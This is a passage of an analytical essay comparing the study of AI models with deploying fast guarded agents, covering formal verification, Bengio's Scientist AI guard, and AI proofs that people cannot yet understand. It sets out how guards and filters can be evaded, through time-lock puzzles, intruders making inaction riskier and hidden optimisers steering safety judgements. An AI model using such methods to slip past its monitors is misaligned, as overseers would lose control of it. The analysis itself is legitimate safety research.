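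A readable rule found by AI also helps run Google's data centres. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent, uses language models to propose changes to a program, tests the results and keeps the best. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve had found a short rule for deciding which machine in a data centre should take which job. By then the rule had been running for over a year and recovered on average 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources. The engineers preferred it to a neural network trained for the same purpose, partly because they could read it, debug it and predict what it would do.

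This is good evidence that a readable rule can compete with a network on a task that runs at machine speed. It is weaker evidence for microscope AI, because a system that writes, tests and rewrites code is an agent, even if it works on a simulation and people approve the result. An actor that only wanted no AI system in control of its data centres could have found the rule this way, but one that refused to deploy any agent could not.

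### Proofs by the million lines

Progress has been fastest in writing code to a specification and proving it correct. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. They call this vericoding, in contrast to vibe coding, where a user describes a program in plain language and hopes for the best. Each model usually had five attempts per task and saw the checker's error messages in between. The success rates depended heavily on the language:

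| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% |
| Rust, with the checker Verus | 44% | 31% |
| Lean | 27% | 18% |

The first column gives the figures Tegmark quotes in his talk. He also says that success at the easier task of proving existing code correct rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. The 68 per cent is for a single model, but the 96 per cent combines the results of several. The best single model reached 89 per cent, still a steep rise.

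Most of the tasks take fewer than 100 lines of code, and longer solutions failed more often. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successes by hand, they found that about 9 per cent had a specification that was too weak and another 15 per cent had one badly translated from another language. These proofs were valid, but they proved something other than what the task's writer had intended.

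In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that its model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). The project took a few weeks, whereas work of this kind had previously taken experts years.

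The team started from fuzz tests, programs that feed a library huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can try only some inputs, but according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 test programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. The proof holds for a model of one type of processor, RISC-V, running one thread at a time, and it does not exclude other kinds of bug. Claude also fixed bugs it found along the way.

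Most people run these libraries on other processors. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a first step towards verification on the x86 chips in most laptops and servers, a proof that covers a complete program from start to exit. The proof's assumptions include one specific processor and no outside interference. It also allows the program to crash before its main part begins.

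In *AlphaProof Code*, from Google DeepMind, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used a team of AI agents to prove security properties of code as it runs on a processor. The code is from Signal, a messaging app that many people depend on. One property is that someone who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which only a machine has to check. The proof relies on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and the description of the processor.

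These results greatly shorten the last part of learning time. If a proof that once took years now takes weeks, a verified response to a new problem becomes realistic within a few months. Theorem wants to reduce the human share of the work further. Its blog post *lf-lean* proposes that, for some classes of task such as translating code, people define a generator of specifications once, so that the effort of oversight stays constant no matter how many programs there are. This would fit Liang's expectation that high-level specifications would shrink the human share without eliminating it.

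None of these projects extracted knowledge from a network's internals, and extraction, the second step of the method, has had no comparable success. The libraries and the Signal code already existed, so the proofs concern human knowledge, and deployed AI agents produced them. A strict user of microscope AI can still benefit, because anyone can run the checker on a published proof and install the software without trusting the proof's author. But that user would be relying on other people's agents for the work, which doesn't help if those people are the rivals.

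### Skills that do not fit into a program

When Tegmark and Omohundro claim that verified code will perform as well as the network, they assume that the network learned an algorithm somebody could write down. All the MIPS tasks could be solved by such an algorithm, since the researchers wrote the list with known algorithms in mind. A network that translates between languages may instead have learned a vast number of small regularities, each with exceptions. A program that captured them all would be as unreadable as the network, so a readable program would have to leave some out and would translate worse.

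Knowing how the world works is different from knowing what to do. The rules of go fit on a page, but nobody can write down what a strong go network has learned about playing well. Knowing how the world works is often enough. An engineer who has learned a new law of airflow from a model can use ordinary methods to design a controller that responds within milliseconds. But if the model's advantage lies in judgement over thousands of dissimilar positions, a version that people can read loses much of it. Some urgent tasks, such as steering or breaking a circuit, need only a compact rule, while a contest against a skilled opponent may depend on judgement more like that needed in go.

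Tegmark conjectures in his talk that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with its intelligence. He says that cats cannot code, while people can write down a modest fraction of what they know. He offers no measurements, and even if he is right, the amount of knowledge that people cannot extract could still grow. Suppose one model holds 100 units of useful knowledge and people can extract 10 per cent of it. Its successor holds 1,000 units and people can extract 20 per cent. People then get 200 units instead of 10, but an opponent who runs the second model directly has 800 units that they lack, up from 90 with the first.

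People could also leave the network in place and prove something about it directly, for example that it never sends a command outside a safe range. This would avoid the loss, and nobody would have to understand the network's reasoning. But the network would then be acting, so it would be an agent, even with the guarantee.

### Requirements that nobody has written down

A proof is only as good as its specification, which Tegmark and Omohundro leave to humans, with AI assistance. They consider some important cases easy, such as specifying that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials, so the intrusion would not violate the specification.

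Software is full of rules that programmers follow without stating them. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with flaws that break such rules. For example, a shop's program might let a customer claim the same refund twice. The program does not crash, so automated tools rarely detect the flaw, and the proofs for the 123 libraries would not rule it out either. Somebody first has to think of the rule and write it down. AI can help find such rules, but people again need time to learn enough to decide whether they are the right ones.

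Safety is harder to prove outside the computer. Tegmark and Omohundro's DNA synthesis machine would require a proof that a product is safe for humans, but biology has no formal theory from which such a proof could start, a difficulty they list among their open problems. Engineers would also have to bound the error in their mathematical model of a physical device. The device's sensors would have to be trustworthy too, since an attacker can feed false images to a camera. The rocket is again the easy case, because physicists can calculate how far their equations are likely to be off.

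Even inside the computer, a proof always leaves something uncovered. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on a verified version of zlib, a common compression library. Odd inputs exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that the verified program needs in order to run. The proof did not cover the runtime, but it did reduce the number of places where a flaw could be, which is very useful to a defender with limited time.

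### Opponents who change their methods

A fixed rule works well for a problem that does not change, such as the physics of a rocket. But an opponent's methods may change, and each time they do, people have to learn again.

A simple model shows how much this costs. It comes from no published work and serves only this comparison. Suppose an opponent changes method every T days, and people need L days to understand the new method with the help of a model, write a response, verify it and install it. For the first L days of each period the old response is useless, and for the rest the new one works. The share of time with a working response is

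1 − L/T if L is less than T, and 0 otherwise.

In the first case, the opponent changes method every 90 days and people take 9 days to relearn. The response works 90 per cent of the time, so an actor without agents can manage reasonably well. In the second case, AI has helped the opponent to change every 10 days. People still need 9 days, so the response works only 10 per cent of the time. To get back to 90 per cent, they would have to relearn within a day. If the opponent changes every 9 days, the response never works. The trading firm in the previous section was in the same position.

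The model understates the defender's coverage in some ways. Opponents sometimes return to old methods, and a defender who has kept the old responses can use them at once. If half of all changes are returns to old methods, coverage in the second case rises from 10 to 55 per cent. An opponent may also see no reason to change until a response starts to work. T is then L plus the time it takes to find a new method, so every response works for a while. This may help the defender very little. With L at 9 days, an opponent who finds a new method within an hour of being stopped leaves the defender covered for about half of one per cent of the time.

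In other ways the model is too optimistic. It counts days, but an attacker may need only one uncovered day to do all the damage they want. It also assumes that a finished response goes into service on schedule. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* warns that even when verified code exists, the people who need it may not adopt it. Their delay counts towards L just as time spent on interpretability does, and better interpretability will not shorten the delay.

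The best answer to a changing opponent is a response that does not depend on the opponent's method. A rule that recognises one particular attack stops being useful when the opponent changes the attack. A proof that a program has no memory errors holds against every attack of that type, including those nobody has invented yet, as long as its assumptions about the machine are true. For those attacks, T no longer matters. This is why people who expect fast attacks want to harden computers beforehand, and why power grids and markets have protections that trip whatever the cause. An opponent shut out in this way will turn to what no specification covers, such as stolen passwords, unstated rules and the people who run the system, and the defender will again have to relearn at human speed.

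## The view that study and fast AI systems should divide the work

Defending against an attack can't wait for people to update their understanding, so some researchers would let an AI system act in the meantime, but limit what it can do or have a second system check it. People would keep studying models and use what they learn to set the limits.

The most developed proposal of this kind comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who launched the nonprofit LawZero in 2025. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals. One part generates theories to explain the data, and another uses them to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. The system considers several theories at once, so if two fit the data equally well and only one implies that an action is harmful,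 its estimate of how likely the action is to cause harm reflects both.

Scientist AI is closer to Karnofsky's tool AI than to a microscope, because people ask it questions and it gives answers and reasons in words. Like microscope AI, it uses a model that learns by predicting and gets no reward for the effects of its predictions. Scientists could use it at their own pace to suggest theories and experiments. For urgent tasks, its more important use is as a guard on other AI systems.

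### How the check works

In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio reduces the guard to one question: is the proposed action likely to cause harm? If so, the system rejects it. In more detail, the check goes as follows:

1. Another AI system proposes an action.
2. Scientist AI generates the plausible readings of a safety rule that people have written.
3. It estimates the probability that the action breaks at least one of those readings.
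4. If the probability is above a threshold, the guard blocks the action. Otherwise the action goes ahead.

*AI Safety* (2026), an outside discussion of the design, gives a software patch as an example of an action to check. Suppose an agent wants to install a patch at a hospital that allows at most a 1 per cent chance of serious disruption to care (all numbers here are invented). The guard estimates a 2 per cent chance and blocks the patch, and staff look at it in the morning. Now suppose an intruder is already encrypting the hospital's files, and doing nothing carries a 10 per cent chance of serious disruption. The guard still blocks the patch, although installing it would reduce that chance to 2 per cent.

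Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, use a relative measure instead. They compare the harm expected if the system releases an output with the harm expected if it withholds it, and they make the comparison in log-odds, which for a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). The added harm is

Δ = log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld

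with negative values counted as zero. The guard withholds the output if Δ reaches a threshold α. Applied to the hospital's patch, with α set at 0.5, the two rules give different results:

| Situation | Risk if the action goes ahead | Risk if the guard blocks it | Δ | Fixed limit of 1% | Relative limit of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2% | 1% | 0.70 | Block | Block |
| Attack, careful action | 2% | 10% | 0 | Block | Allow |
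| Attack, crude action | 9% | 10% | 0 | Block | Allow |

The relative rule allows any action that is no worse than doing nothing, so it correctly allows the careful action but also allows the crude one. An intruder can therefore loosen the check by making inaction more dangerous. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes withholding is the cautious choice. Holding back is itself risky in most urgent tasks, and they write that in such cases the threshold needs a separate analysis and an agent needs a cautious default to fall back on.

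The 2025 paper suggests that after a rejection, the guard could refer the case to people, or a simpler AI that is guaranteed to stay within narrower bounds could take over. If the time budget is two seconds, only the simpler system, which could be a prepared response, is fast enough.

Fast agents also take many small steps, and harm can build up across them. Ten actions that each add 0.4 to the log-odds of harm would each stay under a limit of 0.5. If their effects add up, they raise a 1 per cent risk to about 36 per cent. Bengio and colleagues therefore define a second limit, on the harm that the guarded system adds over its whole run.

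### Speed, and defence against hostile agents

Scientist AI should be able to answer quickly, because most of the computation happens during training. But Bengio and colleagues compare a network's immediate answer to human intuition, which is prone to bias and open to manipulation. They would let the system spend extra time working out explanations, which improves its estimates and can help it close a loophole while someone is trying to exploit it. The slower answers are therefore the most likely to withstand an adversary. How slow they would be is unknown, since the system was still being built in November 2026, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*.

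The 2025 paper also requires the guard to be at least as capable as the agent it guards, so that the agent cannot easily get around it. A guard that capable may need about as long to judge an action as the agent needs to propose it. If each takes a tenth of a second, the check halves the agent's speed. That is a real disadvantage against a rival with no check, but a person who takes ten seconds to approve each action would make the agent about a hundred times slower. A guard that reasoned for five seconds would make it about fifty times slower, losing much of the advantage over a person.

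A guard can only block actions that are submitted to it, and an attacker won't submit any. It can make a defender's own agents safer to use, but it can't stop an attack by itself. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues write that a safe superintelligent agent "may be necessary to defend humanity against a rogue system", since treaties and regulation can reduce the risk of such a system but not remove it. They want researchers to use Scientist AI to find out whether such an agent could be built safely, because an untrusted agent given that task might propose code with hidden back doors. Hubinger had a similar hope for microscope AI.

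Bengio has since moved closer to building agents himself. In April 2026 he told Robert Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, that the guard would come first and an agentic Scientist AI next, because the world is demanding agents. The predictor would estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal safely, and the system would choose its actions based on those estimates.

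The safety case does not yet extend that far. Its central result, from the 2026 paper, is a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Before training starts, some share of the possible predictors at each level of error is dangerous. R is the largest of these shares, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply it. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a billion. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated misjudgements, and that C is small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. They have proved the bound but have not measured R or C.

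The result does not cover harm from unintended errors, questions designed to fool the predictor, or agents built on top of it. An actor under attack would have to worry about all three. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges these limits and describes agentic extensions as current research.

### Narrow services and a division between knowing and acting

Another way to limit a running system is to give it a narrow task. Bengio and colleagues think that narrow agents, such as those that drive cars, might be safe to operate if their knowledge and possible actions are confined to one domain, although they warn that narrow systems could collude.

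Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, based his account of advanced AI on this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that superintelligence could be a large collection of services rather than one agent with lasting goals. Each service would perform a bounded task with limited time and resources, then deliver its result. One service might design a circuit and another might test it. Together, the services could do everything a general agent can do, including developing new services. Some services could be agents within their own tasks.

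A service with limited powers can give people time to decide. Suppose a network-defence service may cut any computer off from the network for ten minutes and may do nothing else. It acts within a second, without human approval, and a person then has ten minutes to decide whether to extend the cut. A false alarm interrupts one machine's work for ten minutes. But an attacker who learned how to trigger the service could use it to shut down the whole network, so it would also need a limit on how many machines it can cut off at once.

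Drexler expected that a world with extensive security services already in place could withstand even superintelligent agents with bad goals. His model is less convincing when a response needs many services to work together within seconds. People cannot coordinate the services that fast, and an AI system with wide discretion to do so starts to look like the general agent Drexler wanted to avoid.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, objected to Gwern's framing of the question and argued that tools and agents specialise more than they compete. He compared a large language model to a forklift that does the heavy lifting. By his estimate in 2023, developers spent 99.9 per cent of the computation behind a chatbot on training a network to predict text, and very little on adapting it to its job. A model that learns through trillions of small adjustments cannot wait for the outcome of a real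 action before each one. A trading agent would therefore be a thin layer on top of a very large predictor. Barak did not claim that people must approve every action, or that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits as agents.

If he is right, people can spend months studying the predictor while the thin layer acts at machine speed, and their findings will cover most of what the agent knows. But developers have put a growing share of computation into reinforcement learning since 2023, so more of an agent's skill may now come from practice at acting. Anyone can also add a thin layer easily. The 2025 paper warns that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers.

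### A check is also a deployed system

A guard that approves or blocks every action runs at machine speed, and no person reviews its decisions before they take effect. People may have studied the guard beforehand, but nobody has examined its decision in a new case, so using it is not microscope AI.

Defenders of the guard can reply that it has very little room to act. It keeps no memory between questions, it produces only probabilities, and people choose the threshold. If it wrongly blocks an action, the resulting inaction ordinarily does little damage. This reply is weaker in an emergency, when inaction can be the worst outcome. It is also weaker if the agent submits hundreds of options and the guard picks the one with the lowest risk, because the guard is then choosing what happens.

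Study could still make the guard more trustworthy. The 2026 paper concedes that the predictor might hold beliefs it cannot express in words, and that a hidden optimiser inside it might give coherent explanations while steering its safety judgements. Interpretability researchers could look for both problems before anyone relied on the guard, since they can study it long before an attack.

### Whether a guard can screen a capable agent

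*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some models cannot be made safe by an outside filter. The main result, which concerns filters on a model's input, relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic method for quickly locking a message that nobody can open without a long calculation. The calculation has to run in sequence, so extra processors do not help. If a harmful instruction takes ten seconds to unlock, a model that runs for ten seconds can read and follow it, but a filter with only one second cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one.

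This matters for urgent tasks because they create pressure for the guard to be faster than the agent. Bengio and colleagues' requirement that the guard and agent be equally capable addresses the result in theory, but only if the guard also has enough time to use that capability.

Another theorem concerns output filters. For any model, Ball and colleagues can construct a similar one and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter can tell harmful outputs from harmless ones, even if the filter runs longer than the model. They apply this result directly to Scientist AI, and also ask why anyone would use the untrusted agent at all if the guard is as intelligent as the agent.

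The theorems show that such models can exist, but not that ordinary models behave this way. Ball and colleagues accept that their construction may be contrived, but note that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows a related limit. When a model can write any text, a guard can block everything forbidden and pass everything allowed only if some algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the policy. The result doesn't show how often guards fail in practice, and a guard may still be able to enforce particular policies exactly.

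Narrow services are easier to guard. If a system can issue only twenty commands, a simple program can reliably block the ones that are never allowed. This limits the worst that can happen, but the program cannot determine whether a permitted command is wise at a given moment, because that depends on the state of the world. A guard still has to predict the effects of permitted commands.

One answer to why anyone would use the untrusted agent is that companies already do. In the longer term, Bengio would drop it. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, the same model would serve as both agent and guard, so neither would be trying to outwit the other. This is consistent with much of what Ball and colleagues argue, since intelligence and judgement would be in one system. But if the model overlooks a harm when it proposes an action, it may overlook it again when it checks the action.

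Cost is a further obstacle. A guard as capable as the best agents has to be trained at a similar scale, which costs billions of dollars according to Wiblin's summary, while LawZero had raised about $35 million. Critics say Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. LawZero could adapt existing models much sooner, but the adapted models would lack the mathematical guarantees.

### Exceptions that spread

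Permission to use agents in emergencies may spread to routine work. Once a company has paid for a guarded agent that can repair its network during an attack, using the same agent for routine maintenance costs little extra. The people who decide what counts as urgent may also save money by calling routine work urgent. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that the pressure to automate work and cut costs is "irresistible". The same pressure would affect emergency permissions, though he was not speaking about those.

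Competition can widen the exception even if everyone applies it honestly. Suppose the rule allows an agent to act only when a person would need longer than the task's time budget. As attackers get faster, time budgets shrink, and more tasks qualify without anyone changing the rule.

The best safeguard is a test based on measured times rather than somebody's sense of urgency. One model is ONR's comparison of the time available with the time required at nuclear plants. A similar rule for agents could require these measurements for each task and let each permission lapse after a year. People could spend that year studying what the agent did and turning it into a prepared response, after which the task would no longer need the agent. This would counter the spread only where someone has the authority to enforce the rule, as the regulator that inspects nuclear operators does. There may be no such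 authority over a company that uses agents on its own network.

### What this view concedes to the other two

This view concedes to Gwern's side that some tasks leave no time for a person to decide, and that a model people only study does nothing in that time. Bengio and colleagues go further, allowing that defence against a rogue system may require a superintelligent agent. If it does, study alone is not a sufficient strategy, although it may still determine whether such an agent is safe to use.

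People who favor this division agree with those who want to prepare everything in advance that a proof or a well-understood rule is better than a guard's estimate wherever people can produce one in time. Even a guarded agent depends on preparation, because people have to define harm, choose the threshold, list the permitted commands and build the fallback in advance. The running AI then handles the cases nobody prepared for, where the guard is also likely to have the least evidence.

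## Whether science waits for experiments or for human understanding

Microscope AI should do best in scientific research, most of which involves no attacker and no need to act within seconds. When experiments take years, studying a model also adds little to the total time. That argument holds only while experiments stay slow, and it doesn't account for any harm the delay causes.

### What intelligence cannot speed up

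The best-known account of what holds science back comes from someone who expects AI to transform it. Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from 2024 by the chief executive of Anthropic, imagines AI systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Millions of copies work at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei asks how much faster science would then go, and guesses at five things that would limit it:

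- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to follow one another because each builds on the last.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, and even a much better mind could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- **People.** Laws, trial requirements and habits slow things down.
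- **Physical laws.** Nobody can get round these at all.

He expects AI to eventually find ways around some of these limits, for instance by developing laboratory methods that replace animal experiments. He guesses that biology could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, roughly a tenfold speed-up. He is very sceptical that it could make 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments and equipment development take a certain number of rounds however clever the researchers are.

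A supporter of microscope AI can use Amodei's list of limits but not his tenfold speed-up, because the speed-up assumes an AI agent. Amodei describes a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and runs them, through laboratory robots or by telling people what to do. He says he does not mean AI as a tool for analysing data.

Amodei also gives a reason to doubt that experiments are always the slow step. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology. One of them is CRISPR, a method for editing genes. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system it comes from, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it for general gene editing. For most of that time, they lacked the idea. If AI raised the rate to ten such discoveries a year, biologists could still spend six months understanding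 each one, since different groups could work in parallel. It would be harder to recognise a discovery as important as CRISPR among thousands of lesser findings.

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turned Amodei's question into an economic model. Research consists of many tasks, and the weakest ones hold back the rest. In Jones's main example, machines of all kinds account for a third of research spending, and the bottlenecks are about as strong as an earlier study estimated for the median scientific field. If the machines became infinitely good at what they already do, research would go only 2.25 times faster. If they also took over human tasks, and people kept a share ρ of the tasks they do now, the ceiling would be

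(⅔ × ρ)⁻²

Research could go at most four times faster if people keep three-quarters of their tasks, and at most 225 times faster if they keep a tenth. By the same formula, people could keep about 47 per cent of their tasks and research could still go up to ten times faster, which seems to leave plenty of room for human understanding.

However, the model overstates the speed-up for a single project, because it lets a laboratory spend the money it saves on more people for the remaining tasks. More people can run more experiments, but ten people do not understand one result ten times as fast as one person. If understanding takes a tenth of a project's time and nobody can shorten it, Amdahl's law caps the speed-up at a factor of 10, far below 225. Jones also expects AI's effect to differ by field. It could be enormous in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking,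 and modest in drug development, where much of the work is experiment.

### Three cases with the same six months

The US Food and Drug Administration describes three phases of trials in people before a drug is approved. The first, on safety and dosage, usually takes several months. The second takes up to two years, and the third takes one to four. Laboratory and animal work comes before the trials, and a review of 6 to 10 months comes after them. Ten years is a reasonable rough estimate for the whole process.

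The table shows what would happen in three cases if people spent six months studying the model to understand it. The figures are illustrative, and all three cases assume that nothing else can happen during that time.

| Case | Everything else | Understanding | Total | Share spent on understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug programme today | 9.5 years | 6 months | 10 years | 5% |
| The same programme, other steps ten times faster | 11.4 months | 6 months | 17.4 months | 34% |
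| Mathematical proof | 5 days | 6 months | about 187 days | 97% |

In the first case, a team that didn't stop to understand how its drug works would finish 5 per cent sooner. Few teams would give up that understanding to save so little time. In the second case, skipping it would bring the drug out after 11 months instead of 17. A mathematician who skipped it would have the proof in five days, about 37 times faster.

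The second case is close to what Amodei hopes for. He attributes much of the slowness of clinical trials to drugs that barely work, because only a huge study can detect a small benefit. Regulators approved the Covid vaccines, which worked very well, in nine months. He thinks medicine could be transformed even if each drug took about a year from start to finish. Six months of study would then make the process 50% longer.

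A drug team can reduce the delay from studying the model by doing it during the clinical trial. Doctors watch the volunteers and stop the trial if something goes wrong, so the team can carefully act on an idea that people only partly understand. A mathematician has no similarly slow step during which to study the model.

Automated laboratories shift drug research from waiting for experiments towards waiting for human understanding, though by less than one might expect. Suppose a question takes six rounds of experiments, and in each round cells grow for 14 days, staff handle them for two, and researchers spend five days interpreting the results. The whole job takes 126 days. A robot that handled the cells instantly would save only 12 days. If it also tested many more conditions at once, two rounds might be enough, but researchers would have far more results to interpret in each round. If that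 took them 15 days a round, the job would take 58 days. Interpretation would take 30 of those days and cell growth 28, so automation would have made human understanding the slowest step.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

In mathematics, understanding proofs has already become slower than producing them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results at once. Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day, in *The Mathocalypse*, that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. One of them settles the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and used an AI model, Astra, to piece together claims scattered across it.

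On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. He had found it with Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a proof language. The next day, independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on it and confirmed every step, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Mathematicians usually need months to check a major proof.

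Mathematicians do not yet understand the proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge first said the written version was over 250,000 pages long. He later called that figure a joke and said it was really 60,000, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. At three minutes a page, which is very fast for mathematics, reading 60,000 pages would take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work.

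New results kept arriving in the meantime. Three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) describes a dinner the following evening where he and his colleagues were still trying to take this in when they learned that OpenAI had settled how fast the work of multiplying two matrices must grow with their size. The upper bound came in October and the matching lower bound in November. A group that set aside six months to understand the upper bound would have been about a quarter of the way through when the lower bound appeared.

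A profession can study many results at once, but the number of teams limits how many. If each result takes one team six months, 372 results take 186 team-years. If OpenAI released that many every year, keeping up would require 186 teams working on nothing else. With fewer teams, the backlog would grow every year.

These results are less damaging to microscope AI than they appear from the 97 per cent figure, because people can understand a theorem in two senses. They can know exactly what it says and that it is true, or they can know why it is true. The first requires only the statement and a proof checker. It took a day for the Riemann hypothesis, and it is enough for an engineer who only wants to use a theorem. People spend the months or years working out why the theorem is true.

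Many mathematicians care mostly about human understanding. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that something that gives people no insight should not count as a proof at all. Terence Tao, whom McBurnett also quotes, wants mathematicians to get less credit for being first and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result, refereeing it and eventually finding its right proof instead of its first one.

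### A conference that tests whether authors understand their papers

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted rules for 2027 that address this concern. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. The committee worries that speakers will be unable to answer basic questions about their own work.

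At STOC, each author may appear on at most five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. At least one author must also record, and be visible in, a 20-to-30-minute video that explains the paper's main ideas and difficulties. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026), expects the video to check that somebody understands the paper and to make generating papers from a few prompts more work. He worries that it will hurt authors who are not native English speakers.

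STOC's committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, after about 800 in each of the two previous years. The conference's public list shows 1,665. Their videos would run for 555 to 830 hours in total. Nobody has to watch them, but if the committee's 99 members divided them up, each would have roughly six to eight hours to watch.

The rules are good evidence that writing papers is no longer the slow step in this field. The video deadline came two weeks after the paper deadline, so the committee evidently expects authors to understand a result by about the time they submit it. A laboratory that studied models could adopt a similar test and refuse to act on a finding until someone on its staff could explain it to sceptical colleagues for half an hour. But the rules apply only to people who want to speak at STOC, so anyone who wants only the theorem can skip the video.

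### Whether science can do without the understanding

An actor might let AI produce results faster than people can understand them and accept the backlog. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this could slow science. The number of papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they collect, stayed constant or slowed. They conclude that producing more papers is like adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the jam.

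Narayanan and Kapoor think much of what holds science up is the need for human understanding. Their best example is the mathematician William Thurston, who as a young man proved the main theorems in foliation theory, a branch of geometry. People told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field, and graduate students stopped entering it. Thurston thought plenty of interesting questions remained. But newcomers found his write-ups hard to follow, and with the famous theorems already proved, there was little credit left to earn. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that AI will do this to many fields at once, by solving the open problems and leaving nobody with a reason to learn why the solutions work.

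They also fear that accurate predictions will lead people to keep bad theories. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could predict the planets' positions well, by adding small circles to the orbits whenever their predictions were wrong. The model with the Sun at the centre was much simpler but no more accurate, so a network trained to predict would have given nobody a reason to switch.

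Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* describes a large study in which scientists who used AI wrote more papers, received more citations and were promoted sooner, while research that used AI covered a smaller set of questions. These are correlations, and the scientists who took up AI may already have differed from the others.

A commenter on a repost of the essay objected that Narayanan and Kapoor were describing the language models of July 2025, while the forecasts they criticise concern much stronger systems. The objection looks stronger after the proofs of 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that people will make the next advance and so must understand the last one. In mathematics, AI now makes advances that people have not digested, and it may also be able to build on them. The assumption is more likely to hold in laboratory science, where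 people still choose most of the questions and have to notice when a theory has stopped working.

Where Narayanan and Kapoor are right, their argument favours microscope AI. If later progress depends on understanding, an actor that skips the months of studying a model will move faster at first but more slowly later. Narayanan and Kapoor place most fields between pure mathematics, where understanding is the goal, and weather forecasting, where a good forecast is enough.

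### How much people have learned from models, and how long it took

The most careful test of whether experts can learn from a model's internals is *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, a chess study by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023). They looked for directions in AlphaZero's internal activity that correspond to a plan, then kept only the concepts that were both new and teachable. A concept counted as new if it contained information that appeared in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and as teachable if it helped another network that had not known it to choose better moves.

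Four of the world's strongest grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated three or four of the concepts. Next they saw the same positions with the lines AlphaZero had calculated, but no explanation in words. Finally, they tried to solve new positions for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The scores below are totals of puzzle counts calculated from the published percentages.

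| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

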